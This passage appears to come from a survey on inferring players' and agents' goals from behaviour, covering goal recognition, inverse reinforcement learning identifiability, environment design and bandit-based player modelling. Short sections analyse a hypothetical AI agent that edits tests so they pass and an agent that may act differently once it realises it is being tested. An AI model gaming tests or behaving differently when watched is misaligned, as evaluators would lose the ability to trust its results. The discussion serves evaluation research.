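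The main test case is Crystal Island, a game that teaches microbiology to 13-year-olds. The student arrives at a research camp where people are falling ill and has to find the cause by reading, talking to characters and testing food in a laboratory. In *Goal Recognition with Markov Logic Networks for Player-Adaptive Games*, Ha, Rowe and colleagues (2011) used records of 77,182 actions by 137 students to try to predict which of seven goals a student was pursuing, such as speaking with the cook or submitting a diagnosis. Their program combined 13 weighted rules about actions, locations and progress in the story. It was right for 48.4% of actions, compared with 26.6% for a frequency baseline.

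In *Deep LSTM-Based Goal Recognition Models for Open-World Digital Games*, Min, Mott and colleagues later reached 67.7% accuracy on the same data with a neural network that reads actions in order, compared with 55.2% for an improved set of rules. The network's accuracy peaked when students were about a fifth of the way to a goal and then fell for a while, perhaps because they were crossing the large outdoor area that leads to every building.

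These figures, including the 67.7%, measure how accurately the next goal a student achieves can be predicted, which may not be the goal the student is pursuing. The researchers didn't know what the students were trying to do, so they labeled each action with the next goal the student achieved. If a student wanders around the camp for ten minutes, happens to enter the dining hall and talks to the cook, all ten minutes count as pursuing that conversation. Ha and colleagues acknowledge that an action may give the student a goal instead of resulting from one.

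Kim and colleagues used goals that students stated themselves. In a later version of the game, 144 students could set goals and make plans in a planning tool, and the researchers sorted these goals into five classes. They fine-tuned T5, a small language model, on the game logs. They also gave it counterevidence, meaning actions that never occurred in the training data around that point in pursuing a given goal. This resembles Bayes's rule, in which an action that is very unlikely under a goal is strong evidence against that goal.

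The measure was macro-F1, which scores each class from 0 to 100%, counting both missed cases and false alarms, then averages the classes equally. The best earlier kind of network scored 45.2%, T5 alone 51.5%, and T5 with counterevidence 56.5%. Nearly all of the five-point gain from counterevidence came from one class, forming a diagnosis, whose score rose from 49.1% to 74.3%. That class made up only 6% of the data, so the benefit needs to be confirmed on more students.

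Stated goals can also be unreliable. Some students didn't update their plans when they switched goals, and Kim and colleagues doubt that players always know their goals in advance. *Enhancing Multimodal Goal Recognition in Open-World Games with Natural Language Player Reflections* reports that models that combined students' written reflections with game logs predicted goals better than models that used either alone.

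### Letting a language model propose the goals

Like the classifiers in the last section, Bayes's rule can't return a goal that isn't on the analyst's list. If the player on the detour was looking for a friend, the probabilities of loot and speed will still add up to 100%. Recent methods use language models to write the list, and often to estimate the likelihoods.

*Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) gives the example of Carol, who is planning a surprise party for Alice and doesn't know what food she likes. A language model proposes some preferences Alice might have. At each step, it lists six things she might do next and estimates how likely each action would be under each preference. It then updates the probability of each preference based on what Alice did.

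*Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) describes an earlier method that adds and removes candidate goals during a conversation. A language model simulates the user with each goal, and the program checks how well the user's real words fit each simulation.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *AutoToM*, automated the choice of model too. Their program first decides which mental states are relevant, such as a goal or a belief. A language model then proposes possible values for them and estimates probabilities, which the program combines using Bayes's rule. If the answer is too uncertain, the program adds another mental state or looks at earlier events. On five sets of questions about what people in stories and videos want or believe, the program averaged 80.9%, compared with 63.4% for GPT-4o, the language model it uses, when asked directly.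 The gain was large for questions with very long contexts (from 44% to 75.5%) and small for one set of short stories (from 82.4% to 86.9%). GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these figures don't show how much the extra steps would help a current model.

The program's rule for choosing a model deserves some suspicion. It prefers models with a high value of

U = −H − α × number of mental states

where H is the entropy of the answer, a measure of uncertainty that is 0 for a certain answer and 0.69 for a fifty-fifty one, and α is the penalty for each added mental state. So the program favors models that give confident answers, and a confident answer can be wrong. Zhang and colleagues also report that the language model sometimes proposes irrelevant hypotheses, and may misjudge the probabilities when several hypotheses are similar. The second fault is serious for evaluators, who often need to tell apart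 two goals that differ only slightly.

Language models can also score goals without a separate calculation. In an example from *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026), an agent puts block A on S and then C on A, and the model correctly favors a tower that spells CASH. In another example, after seeing only one action, the model gives every goal the same likelihood on the grounds that nothing distinguishes them yet. That is right only if the action is equally likely under every goal, and the model would have to work out that likelihood for each goal to check.

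When the player is an AI agent, the evaluator may be able to measure likelihoods instead of assuming a β. For the agent that repairs programs, the evaluator could plant the goal of making the program work in one copy and the goal of passing the tests in another, then run each copy 100 times on the same task. If the first copy edits a test in 10 runs and the second in 60, a run in which the original agent edits a test multiplies the odds in favor of the test-passing goal by six. This calculation assumes that the original agent would pursue either goal the way the copies do. A copy that has just read an instruction to pass the tests may pursue that goal much more bluntly than an agent that picked it up in training.

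## What behavior alone cannot settle

Suppose a player finishes a role-playing game with forty healing potions in her bag, having never drunk one. There are several possible reasons:

| Explanation | Kind |
|---|---|
| She hates using things up, even when it would help her win | Goal |
| She was saving them for a harder fight, which never came | Belief |
| She didn't know that they heal | Belief |
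| She got into the habit of fighting without opening her bag | Ability |
| She never got hurt badly enough to need one | Opportunity |

A belief here is what she takes to be true of the game. Ability is how well she turns goals and beliefs into actions, and opportunity is what she had a chance to do in the game. Which explanation is right matters to the studio because it affects what to change. The studio could announce the last fight, label the potions better, add a shortcut key or make the monsters stronger. Each change would help with only one of the explanations, and if she just likes a full bag, the studio has nothing to fix.

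The log can often show whether the player had an opportunity to use the potions, for instance by showing that her health never fell below 90%. The other kinds of explanation are harder to tell apart, and it isn't always clear which kind an explanation belongs to. If she later says she wishes she had used the potions, her dislike of using things up starts to look like a mistake instead of a preference.

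Collecting more of the same kind of data may not reveal a player's goal. A goal is identifiable if unlimited data of that kind would determine it. The uncertainty about Ana's mercy came from having only ten encounters, so it shrinks as more are observed. But if two goals lead to the same actions in every situation in the game, even a million hours of play won't help the analyst tell them apart.

### Many rewards, one way of playing

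Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) works out the full set of reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. When rewards depend only on the player's situation, a reward function belongs to this set if, in every situation, the policy's action leads on average to situations at least as valuable as those any other action leads to.

Any behavior is optimal under a constant reward, because if every situation is worth the same, every action is as good as any other. So if we assume only that the player acts optimally, no record of play can rule out that the player cares about nothing.

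Ng and Russell suggest choosing the reward function under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. This gives a usable answer, but the observed behavior doesn't support that answer over the other reward functions that fit it, since some players only slightly prefer what they chose.

Some of the ambiguity is harmless. In the grid from the first section, the treasure was worth +10 and each move was worth -1. If we double both numbers, the character still ranks all routes the same way. Adding a constant to the reward for every move is also harmless, as long as the character's choices don't affect the number of moves. In the grid they do, because the game ends when the character reaches the treasure. If we add 2 to the reward for every move, each move is worth +1 and the character does best by never reaching the treasure.

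Paying the character for progress is harmless too. Say it gets an extra point for every move that brings it closer to the treasure and loses a point for every move away. Every route from g to the treasure then earns exactly 4 points more than before, because it has to end up four squares closer, so the ranking of routes stays the same. The general form of this change is called potential shaping:

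R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the situation before the move, s′ is the situation after it, and Φ is any score for situations (in this example, minus the distance to the treasure).

Other ambiguities are harmful, because the reward functions agree in this game and lead to different behavior in another. Imagine a character that walks around a chessboard forever, one square at a time, up, down, left or right. Every move takes it from a dark square to a light one or back. Let γ be 0.5, and let the character gain 1 on dark squares and lose 2 on light ones. If it starts on a dark square, its total is

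1 − (0.5 × 2) + (0.25 × 1) − (0.125 × 2) + … = 0

This total is the same for every route, so a character that strongly likes dark squares has no reason to prefer one route to another. It behaves just like a character that doesn't care about color. If the designer lets the characters stand still, the one that likes dark squares will stop on the first dark square it reaches.

### When a second environment is enough

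On the chessboard, the character's liking for the present square cancels out its dislike of the next one. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that this problem is general. A choice reflects the sum of what the player gets now and expects to get later, and the two can't be separated using only a record of choices.

They assume a version of the noisy-choice rule. Suppose the analyst knows the policy π exactly and picks any values v(s) at all for the situations in the game. There is then exactly one reward function that gives those values and also produces the observed policy:

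f(s, a) = ln π(a | s) ÷ β + v(s) − γ × (average of v over the situations that a leads to)

The policy doesn't contain enough information to determine the rewards. Nine squares with four moves each have 36 unknown rewards. The policy gives four probabilities per square, but these add up to 1, so the fourth follows from the other three. That gives 27 independent numbers for 36 unknowns, which leaves nine free choices, one for each square.

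For an example with numbers, suppose that Mara can take a road, worth 0 to her, or a cave that leads to a lake. She takes the cave 88% of the time. With β = 1, the cave route must be worth 2 points to her. Perhaps she likes the cave itself, or perhaps she likes the lake, which she reaches one step later. If γ is 0.9, a lake worth 2.22 points is worth 0.9 × 2.22 = 2 points at the moment she chooses. Two changes would separate these explanations:

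| Change | She likes the cave | She likes the lake |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 88% |
| γ falls to 0.5 | 88% | 75% |
| The cave no longer leads to the lake | 88% | 50% |

(A designer can imitate a lower γ by making the game end at random, because a reward that may never arrive counts for less.)

Cao and colleagues prove that an analyst can determine a reward function, up to an added constant, by observing behavior under that same function with two discount factors or in two sufficiently different environments. In the nine-square game, a second environment adds 27 numbers but no unknown rewards. With more numbers than unknowns, the analyst may also find that no reward function fits both records, which would show that one of the assumptions is wrong.

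The environments have to differ in what the character's actions lead to, so repainting the walls doesn't help. Changing the discount factor γ isn't always enough either. On the chessboard, the colors alternate along every route, so all routes from a given square are equally good for any γ. Letting the character stand still would help, because its actions would then affect which colors it sees.

In practice, small errors in the estimated policy can cause large errors in the estimated reward if the two environments are nearly alike. The analyst also has to know β, which sets the scale of the rewards. Finally, the player has to want the same thing in both environments, which may not be true if the player realizes that the second one is a test.

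### Good at one goal or bad at another

So far the player's way of deciding has been known. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) consider the case where it is unknown. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner includes all of the person's skills, biases and bad habits. An observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R), and has to infer both p and R from it.

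Every reward function fits the observed policy if we pair it with a suitable planner. Three pairs are especially easy to construct:

- The player wants nothing and follows the policy by rote.
- The player wants only to do, at each moment, what the policy prescribes, and always succeeds.
- The player wants never to do what the policy prescribes, and always picks the worst action by this standard.

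If a planner p and reward function R explain the behavior, −R also explains it when paired with a planner that pursues the opposite of its reward function. The character in the grid may be maximizing a total in which treasure counts +10 and each move −1, but it would take the same steps if it were minimizing a total in which treasure counts −10 and each move +1. A player who wins every match may likewise be a skilled player trying to win or a terrible one trying to lose.

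Observing the agent in more environments can't remove this ambiguity, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows the whole policy and can predict every action. The ambiguity becomes a problem when the observer wants to help. Without assumptions about the planner, anything the observer does will fall short, under some reward function, by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

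Scientists usually deal with surplus explanations by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and argue that this doesn't solve the problem:

1. A short program can turn any pair that explains the behavior into the policy, by applying the planner to the reward function.
2. A few more lines turn the policy into each of the three odd pairs.
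3. The odd pairs are therefore at most slightly longer than the simplest explanation there is.
4. A realistic account of a person is longer than that, because it has to specify how biased the person is in every situation.

The first three steps hold in any programming language that can express these operations briefly. The fourth is a conjecture supported by examples. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic planner would have to reproduce the size of such effects accurately.

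The best reply is to deny the fourth step. A realistic account can be very long and still be the shortest one, since human behavior is complicated too. The shortest program that reproduces a person's behavior may work by combining wants with a flawed way of pursuing them. The odd pairs would then be a little longer, because they would need that program to generate the policy.

The reply also points out that the same argument would undermine physics. Physicists explain events by laws and initial conditions, but one could instead propose an empty initial state and a single "law" that lists everything that ever happens. Few people conclude from this that simplicity is useless in physics.

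This seems right about the fourth step, which remains unproven, but it doesn't help with the mirror-image explanation, in which the character in the grid dreads the treasure and acts to bring about what it dreads. A program that minimizes is no longer than one that maximizes, so we can't use simplicity to decide whether the character wants the treasure or dreads it. We can't use prediction either, because both explanations predict the same steps in every possible maze.

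In everyday life, people get past this problem by relying on what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, about what counts as wanting something or making a mistake. For example, we assume that a player who groans after a move regrets it, and that hardly anyone works steadily against their own aims. Observation alone can't establish these assumptions, but people largely share them and often agree about who is being irrational.

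It can be unclear which combination of goal and ability explains an AI agent's behavior. An agent that repairs programs may often edit tests because its goal is to make them pass and it is good at that, or because its goal is a working program and it is bad at judging whether a test is correct. An evaluator can check the agent's judgment on tasks where the goal isn't in doubt, but must still assume that the agent brings the same ability to the task in question.

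### Assuming the wrong kind of player

In practice, analysts choose a model of how players decide and hope it is close enough to how they actually do. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out how far a player can depart from the standard models before the inferred reward function is wrong even with unlimited data.

The model in which players always act optimally is not robust to any departure from that assumption. The noisy-choice rule is more robust. If the real player takes every action now and then, and takes the best action most often in each situation, the inferred reward function still has the right optimal policy, even if the player's slips follow a different pattern from the one assumed. A player who leaves potions in her bag out of habit breaks this condition, because her most frequent action in an emergency isn't the best one for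 her.

If the analyst wants the reward function to rank all policies correctly, not just identify the best one, β is the only part of the noisy-choice rule they can get wrong. When the analyst infers the cost of the detour as well as the value of the chest, a wrong β multiplies every reward by the same number, which doesn't change the ranking. In the last section, a lower β made the same chest seem much more valuable because the cost of the detour was fixed.

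The standard models all fail if they assume the wrong discount factor or are wrong about what actions lead to. Suppose a player can open a chest with 5 coins now or walk three steps to a chest with 10. If the player is impatient (γ = 0.5), the far chest is worth only 10 × 0.5³ = 1.25 coins to them now. With β = 1, they pick the near chest 98% of the time.

An analyst who knows that the near chest is worth 5 can work out the 1.25 from that percentage. But an analyst who assumes γ = 0.9 will mistake the player's impatience for a dislike of the far chest and value its contents at 1.25 ÷ 0.9³ ≈ 1.7 coins. If the designer then puts the two chests side by side, the analyst will wrongly predict that the player takes the smaller one.

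Very mild errors in the model, such as a slightly wrong discount factor γ, can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) showed this by measuring how far the inferred reward is from the true one, not only whether the two match exactly. Its distance between two reward functions runs from 0, when both rank all policies the same way, to 1.

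This can happen when a player is almost indifferent. Suppose a player takes a detour 51 times out of 100, but three of those were slips of the finger. The player deliberately took the detour 48 times and avoided it 49 times, so a model that doesn't account for slips infers a slight liking for the detour instead of a slight dislike. If this is the only choice in the game, the inferred ranking is the reverse of the true one, at a distance of 1.

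Mistakes about opportunity can be just as serious. Skalse and Abate cite earlier work in which a wrong list of the available options sometimes had catastrophic effects on the inferred reward. For example, an analyst who doesn't know that Ben's doors were locked will conclude that he likes killing.

Most of these results show what can go wrong but not how often it does. The planning method of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, for example, usually coped with real people. But the results weaken the case for relying on an inferred reward function when the environment changes. The true reward function carries over, but Skalse and Abate show that, even with a correct model of the player, the inferred one is guaranteed to do so only if nothing changes except where the player starts.

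### The same goal with different beliefs

Even an observer who knows an agent's goal may be unable to predict what the agent will do. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, called red and blue here.

 The AI wants as many patients as possible to recover, and the observer knows this.

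Blood pressure also affects recovery. There are five equally common types of patient, though nobody can see which type a patient is. The AI has learned exactly how often each treatment works at each level of blood pressure. Its internal model of the world could be either A or B:

| Type | Blood pressure | Recovers on | If blood pressure were good: model A | If blood pressure were good: model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
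| 1 | good | blue | blue | blue |
| 2 | poor | blue | neither | red |
| 3 | poor | red | blue | red |
| 4 | good | both | both | both |
| 5 | poor | neither | blue | red |

Both models fit everything that has happened so far. Blue cures three types in five and red cures two, so the AI prescribes blue under either model. Suppose the hospital then deploys it for patients who also take a second drug that gives them all good blood pressure. Under model A, blue cures four types in five and red cures one, so the AI stays with blue. Under model B, blue cures two and red cures four, so it switches to red. No amount of data from the original patients could have shown which it would do, because types 2, 3 and 5 never had good blood pressure.

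The observer can still set limits on how the two treatments compare. Only two of the five types have good blood pressure to begin with. Blue cures both of them and red cures one. The other three types are unknown, so with the second drug the AI might expect blue to cure anywhere from 2/5 to 5/5 of patients, and red from 1/5 to 4/5. Blue's expected cure rate minus red's is therefore between 2/5 − 4/5 = −0.4 and 5/5 − 1/5 = +0.8. This range includes both negative and positive numbers, so the observer can't rule out either treatment.

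With other data, the observer could rule out a choice. Suppose 90 of 100 patients already have good blood pressure, and blue cures 80 of them while red cures 30. Only the results for the other ten are unknown, so with the second drug blue would cure 80 to 90 patients and red 30 to 40. The AI will not choose red, whatever its model predicts for those ten. Bellot and colleagues prove that this kind of calculation gives the best possible answer for such an intervention. Whenever it fails to rule out a decision, some model that fits all the observations favors that decision.

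How much an observer can rule out depends on what else is known:

- If the AI's beliefs about the original patients may be slightly wrong, the range widens. In the original example, allowing an error of up to 0.1 stretches it from −0.4 and +0.8 to −0.55 and +0.88.
- If the AI only notices differences above a certain size, the gap between two treatments has to exceed that size before the observer can rule one out.
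- If the AI learns that something about blood pressure has changed, but not what, the observer can't rule out anything.
- If the observer has also seen the AI at work in other environments, and its beliefs are accurate there too, the range can narrow.

The same approach gives a range for how much harm the AI may believe it is doing. Harm here means the share of patients who fail to recover on blue but would have recovered on red, and in the example the AI could believe this share is anywhere from 0 to 40%. Fairness is harder to judge from behavior. Bellot and colleagues consider a decision fair if, in the AI's own model, a patient would have done equally well as a member of another group. Any behavior is compatible with perfect fairness in this sense, so an observer can never conclude from behavior alone that the AI means to be unfair.

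All of this assumes that the observer knows the AI's goal. Bellot and colleagues also consider an AI that has learned a substitute goal, such as its own idea of what a healthy patient looks like. If they assume only that the AI counts at least 90% of the patients who recover as successes, they can show only that the difference between blue and red is at least −0.64, and the difference between red and blue at least −0.82. Neither lower bound can rise above zero, even if the AI counts every patient who recovers as a success, because it might also count patients who don't recover as successes. To rule out a decision, an evaluator who doesn't know an agent's goal needs evidence about both what the agent counts as success and what it counts as failure.

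## Building situations that separate one preference from another

A designer can build a situation in which two possible goals lead to different choices, while an analyst who has only logs must wait until a player happens to meet one. The situation can be as simple as a fork in the road, with a friend on one path and a treasure chest on the other.

Cao and colleagues proved that a second environment can be enough to determine a reward function, but an experimenter still has to find a suitable one. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how to choose it.

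### What a new environment can reveal

Amin and Singh distinguish two sources of ambiguity. One is representational ambiguity, which comes from how we write a reward function down, as with the doubled rewards in the last section. If four squares are worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 to an agent, we can subtract 1 from each value and divide by 3 to get 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Both lists lead to the same behavior, so no test can tell them apart or needs to. (Subtracting a constant is harmless here because Amin and Singh's agents act forever.) Amin and Singh also count the case of an agent that values everything equally as representational ambiguity. This explanation fits any behavior, so no test can rule it out.

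Experimental ambiguity comes from the particular environment, and a different environment can remove it. In Amin and Singh's example, an agent in a small grid with walls always takes a shortest path to a square called x and stays there. Some of these paths cross another square, y. The agent may value only x, or it may also value y, though less. Walking through y doesn't show which is true as long as y lies on a shortest path to x.

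When the experimenter moves the walls, the agent's new route shows that y is worth something to it. In another maze, the agent goes to y if y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11 steps away. If the discount factor γ is 0.8 and the agent stays wherever it ends up, preferring y at 4 steps to x at 11 means that y is worth at least 0.8⁷, or about 21%, as much as x. Mazes with other distances would narrow the range further.

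### Finding the value of every square

When the experimenter can decide where every action leads, Amin and Singh's procedure has two stages. In the first, the experimenter pairs the squares and lets the agent either stay on its square or move to the other one in the pair. The agent settles on the square it values more. The experimenter then pairs the winning squares and repeats the process, as in a knockout tournament, until only the square the agent values most is left. A similar tournament finds the square it values least.

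The second stage sets a price on every other square. The agent can stay on the square for good, or take a gamble that sends it permanently to the best square with probability p and otherwise to the worst. If the best square counts as 1 and the worst as 0, the gamble is worth p. For a square that is worth 0.7 to the agent, the choices would go like this:

| Chance of the best square | Agent's choice | Value must lie between |
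|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | stays | 0.5 and 1 |
| 0.75 | gambles | 0.5 and 0.75 |
| 0.625 | stays | 0.625 and 0.75 |
| 0.6875 | stays | 0.6875 and 0.75 |
| 0.71875 | gambles | 0.6875 and 0.71875 |

Each choice halves the range, so five choices fix the value to within 1/32 of the distance between worst and best.

A grid of 100 squares would take only about 19 environments: seven to find the best square, seven to find the worst, and five for the gambles. The number is so small because Amin and Singh assume that the experimenter sees the agent's whole policy, meaning what it would do from every square. The experimenter therefore gets answers to 98 questions at once from each of the five gamble environments. A person who answers one question at a time would have to make 490 choices for the gambles alone.

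The procedure also assumes that the agent always plays optimally. If the agent in the table chose wrongly on the first gamble and correctly afterwards, the experimenter would conclude that the square is worth between 0.47 and 0.5. An agent that makes a mistake in 10% of its choices gets all five right 59% of the time. Offering each gamble three times and taking the majority choice raises this to 87%. Real players probably make the most mistakes when the two options are almost equally good, which is also when a mistake affects the estimate least.

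Amin and Singh assume from the start that the player acts optimally, which also rules out a player who dreads the treasure and works towards it anyway. Their tests therefore don't refute that explanation.

Two other assumptions are hard to satisfy with people. The reward function has to stay fixed throughout the tests, but a player who has just found three swords may not care about a fourth. And the value of a gamble has to depend only on its outcomes and their probabilities. A player who dislikes gambling itself will stay put too often, so every square between the best and the worst will seem more valuable than it is.

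### When the experimenter can only move walls

Amin and Singh consider full control over the environment unrealistic, so they also tested a weaker experimenter who can only build walls. They simulated an agent in a 10×10 grid with a reward of 10 on one random square, 1 on five others, and 0 on the rest. A program tracked every reward function that fit the agent's behavior so far. Before each round, it considered ten random mazes, estimated how many of the remaining reward functions each would rule out in the worst case, and picked the one with the highest estimate.

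The error reported here is the largest on any square, averaged over 20 simulations. With a single maze, it was above 5 even for the best maze and settings tested. It fell to 0.97 after 25 randomly chosen mazes and to 0.27 after 25 mazes chosen by the program, which needed only 16 mazes to reach 0.97.

Most of the improvement therefore came from using many different mazes, however they were chosen. But the last reduction in error, from 0.97 to 0.27, matters because the small rewards are worth only 1. A square worth 1 could still look worthless with an error of 0.97, but it stands out clearly once the error falls to 0.27.

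The method in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2024) tolerates mistakes because it assumes the player follows the noisy-choice rule instead of playing optimally. It also chooses the next maze differently, by picking the one where the program's best plan, given the information so far about the player's goals, would on average fall furthest short of what the player could achieve.

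Suppose the program assigns a 60% chance that a player wants the gold and a 40% chance that the player wants the exit, and reaching the right one is worth 1. In a maze where one corridor leads past both, a single plan works for either goal, so the expected loss is 0. In a maze where there is time to reach only one, the best plan is to go for the gold, and the expected loss is 0.4. The program picks the second maze. It would not pick an unsolvable maze instead, because all plans do equally badly there and the expected loss is again 0.

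In their example, the player heads for the nearest of three goals and avoids lava. After watching two walks in each of three chosen mazes, the program had located all three goals and most of the lava. When the maze stayed the same, the player kept going to the same goal, so the program never located the others. Random mazes also failed to reveal all three goals, and some were unsolvable.

The advantage was less consistent in harder tasks, which included a maze with continuous movement and three simulated bodies that learn to hop, run or swim. Kleine Buening and colleagues inferred a reward function from demonstrations and tested it in ten variations of the task that hadn't been used for the demonstrations. In each variation they trained a new agent on the inferred rewards, then scored it by the true ones. On this scale, 0 is random behavior and 100 is the expert's performance:

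| Task | Chosen environments | Random environments | One environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 71 | 53 | 52 |
| Hopper | 52 | 56 | 34 |
| HalfCheetah | 35 | 40 | 16 |
| Swimmer | 69 | 53 | 44 |

Choosing the environments deliberately clearly helped in the maze and may have helped in Swimmer. In the other two tasks, varying them at random worked about as well. An experimenter who can't compute the best test can still learn a lot by varying the situation.

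### Games that choose what to offer next

In *Active Player Modelling*, Togelius, Shaker and Yannakakis (2018) argue that data about players is scarce even though games record so much, because few people will fill in questionnaires or play experimental levels. They propose letting the program choose which level a player gets next. For example, it could train several models on the same data and pick the level on which their predictions differ most.

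For example, three models might all predict that Ana will enjoy a level full of enemies, but give her a 20%, 50% and 90% chance of enjoying one full of gaps. Her next level should have gaps, because her reaction will show that at least one model is wrong. Togelius and colleagues describe how this could work in a version of Super Mario Bros in which players say which of two levels was more fun.

This is a proposal without an experiment. Togelius and colleagues are almost certain that it would speed up learning. They also suggest that players will be most interested in the levels from which the program learns most, but this is much more speculative. The models' predictions may differ most on a level so strange that nobody would enjoy it.

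Thue, Bulitko and colleagues (2007), in *Interactive Storytelling*, built PaSSAGE, a system that chooses what players encounter, although its purpose is to entertain them. It keeps a weight, starting at 1, for each of five player types: fighters, power gamers (who want riches and special items), tacticians (who like to think creatively), storytellers (who like complex plots) and method actors (who like dramatic actions). The game's writers decide in advance how each player response changes the weights. In one example, asking for a reward adds 100 to the player's power gamer weight.

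The writers also mark which types each encounter suits, and the system picks the encounter that best matches the player's weights. Thue and colleagues describe one player's path through a story based on Little Red Riding Hood. Her comments during an opening history lesson brought her weights to 141 for method actor, 101 for power gamer and 41 for storyteller. The system therefore had a friend tell her about bounties she could collect. She wasn't interested, and her power gamer weight fell to 61. Her refusal was useful evidence because she had a chance at a reward.

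Later the system could have sent monsters, but it sent a wizard with a riddle because her storyteller weight had risen. Her fighter weight was still at its starting value of 1. If she also liked fighting, the system missed a chance to detect it. A system that always offers what it predicts a player will like will rarely detect preferences missing from its model.

In a study with 90 students, half played the adaptive story and half played one of two fixed ones. Players rated the adaptive story more fun (74% confidence) and felt more influential in it (71% confidence), but both results were well short of the usual 95%. The highest confidence was 93%, for fun among women who found the game easy to follow. But Thue and colleagues examined several subgroups, so one result like this could easily be luck. The study also didn't test whether the weights described the players correctly.

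Vinogradov and Harrison (2022), in *Using Multi-Armed Bandits to Dynamically Update Player Models*, explain how such a system can reinforce its own error. If it infers that a player likes combat, it adds monsters. The player kills them because they are in the way, and the system counts the kills as further evidence that the player likes combat. Removing the monsters could break the story, so Vinogradov and Harrison add small objects, called distractions, whose only purpose is to test what the player wants.

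The program has to decide which distraction to add. This is a bandit problem, named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler facing several machines with unknown payouts has to divide coins between trying different machines and playing the one that has paid best so far. One simple strategy is to play the best machine so far 80% of the time and a random one otherwise. Here each kind of distraction corresponds to a machine, and the player using the added object counts as a payout.

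Vinogradov and Harrison tested this on simulated players in a small town with plenty to look at, touch and talk to, but nothing to read or eat. Partway through, a player's favorite activity changed. This table covers the cases where the new favorite was reading or eating. It shows how far the program's final estimate was from the player's true preferences, with 0 meaning a perfect match:

| Objects added each turn | Player following the quest | Player drawn to novelty |
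|---|---|---|
| One at random | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| The kind most lacking nearby | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| One chosen by the best bandit strategy | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| One of every kind | 0.02 | 0.20 |

Offering one object of every kind worked best because the player could always choose among all five activities, but it clutters the town. Under every method, preferences were harder to infer for players drawn to novelty, because they used new objects just for being new.

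The bandit strategies look better here than they should, because the program estimates preferences from how often the player does each thing. Once a player's choices show a liking for books, a bandit strategy keeps offering books, so the player reads a lot. Vinogradov and Harrison note that this can make the estimate too high. Dividing each count by the number of opportunities, as with the enemies that Ana and Ben spared, would reduce the problem.

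Gray, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Player Modeling via Multi-Armed Bandits*, tested a bandit strategy on real people. They wanted to encourage walking by letting people compare themselves with others. Some people are motivated more when the others do better, and some when the others do worse. Every day for 21 days, participants logged in to a website and saw four made-up profiles. The program chose whether all four people had walked less than the participant, all four had walked more, or two had walked less and two more. It tried each version three times, then increasingly favored the one followed by the most steps and the highest reported motivation.

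Of the 53 people who enrolled, 48 completed the study, 23 with the bandit strategy and 25 with random choices. Steps rose by 160 over the previous day with the bandit and by 42 with random choices, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.76). Motivation, on a five-point scale, rose by 0.11 during a session with the bandit and by 0.01 with random choices (p = 0.047). The motivation result is less reliable than it looks, because the test treats hundreds of sessions as independent when they come from only 48 people.

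Three days per version is also very little time. Suppose a person's daily steps vary by about 2,600, half the spread in the public data that Gray and colleagues used to prepare the study. Two three-day averages will often differ by 2,000 steps by chance alone, so the program may settle on a version that did well early on by luck. Gray and colleagues plan to compare the program's conclusions with a standard questionnaire on social comparison. Until someone checks this, we can't tell whether the program learned what kind of comparison each person responds to.

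### Tests inside games

Psychologists who build games for assessment usually start from the trait they want to measure. Many follow evidence-centered design, a method associated with Robert Mislevy. Tang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *A Gamified Assessment Tool for Antisocial Personality Traits*, describe its three parts:

1. The capability model defines what the test should measure, for example deceitfulness.
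2. The evidence model lists behavior that would be a sign of it, such as changing information for personal gain.
3. The task model describes situations that give people a chance to behave that way, such as a project in which the player could alter the figures.

The designer therefore decides, before anyone plays, what will count as evidence. In the Neverwinter Nights study, by contrast, researchers looked for links with personality after people had played.

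Tang and colleagues interviewed nine professionals about bad behavior at work and turned their stories into a text game with 10 scenes and 34 questions. They then trained a neural network to predict 286 people's questionnaire scores from their choices in the game. Its predictions correlated at 0.85 with the actual scores, far above anything in the studies of ordinary play. But the game is much like a questionnaire, because it consists of multiple-choice questions about how to act, and the network learned how to weigh the answers from the questionnaire scores. The correlation therefore shows that the game can substitute for the questionnaire, but not whether either can predict who will cheat a colleague.

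Designers can also hide the test. Valerie Shute calls this stealth assessment: the game measures the player through ordinary play, so the player doesn't stop to answer questions and has less opportunity to give a flattering picture. Levy, Solomon and colleagues (2016), in *Grouches, Extraverts, and Jellyfish*, mention this idea but did something more cautious. They put a 60-item personality questionnaire into a game called Bubble Trip, in which the player steers a fish to one of five shells to answer each question. They had 212 people, mostly students, fill in the ordinary questionnaire and then play one of three versions:

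| Version | Bubbles collected | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Bubbles earn points, jellyfish stun the fish | 64 | 15.4 |
| Bubbles earn nothing, no jellyfish | 41 | 7.4 |
| Questions only | – | 6.6 |

Scores on the six traits correlated at 0.87 to 0.96 with those from the ordinary questionnaire, which isn't surprising because the questions were the same. The comparison between versions is more useful. People collected about two-thirds as many bubbles when bubbles earned nothing, so the 64 collected in the full game don't just reflect how much people wanted points. Similarly, more than half of the 15 changed answers seem to come from the bubbles and jellyfish rather than from indecision.

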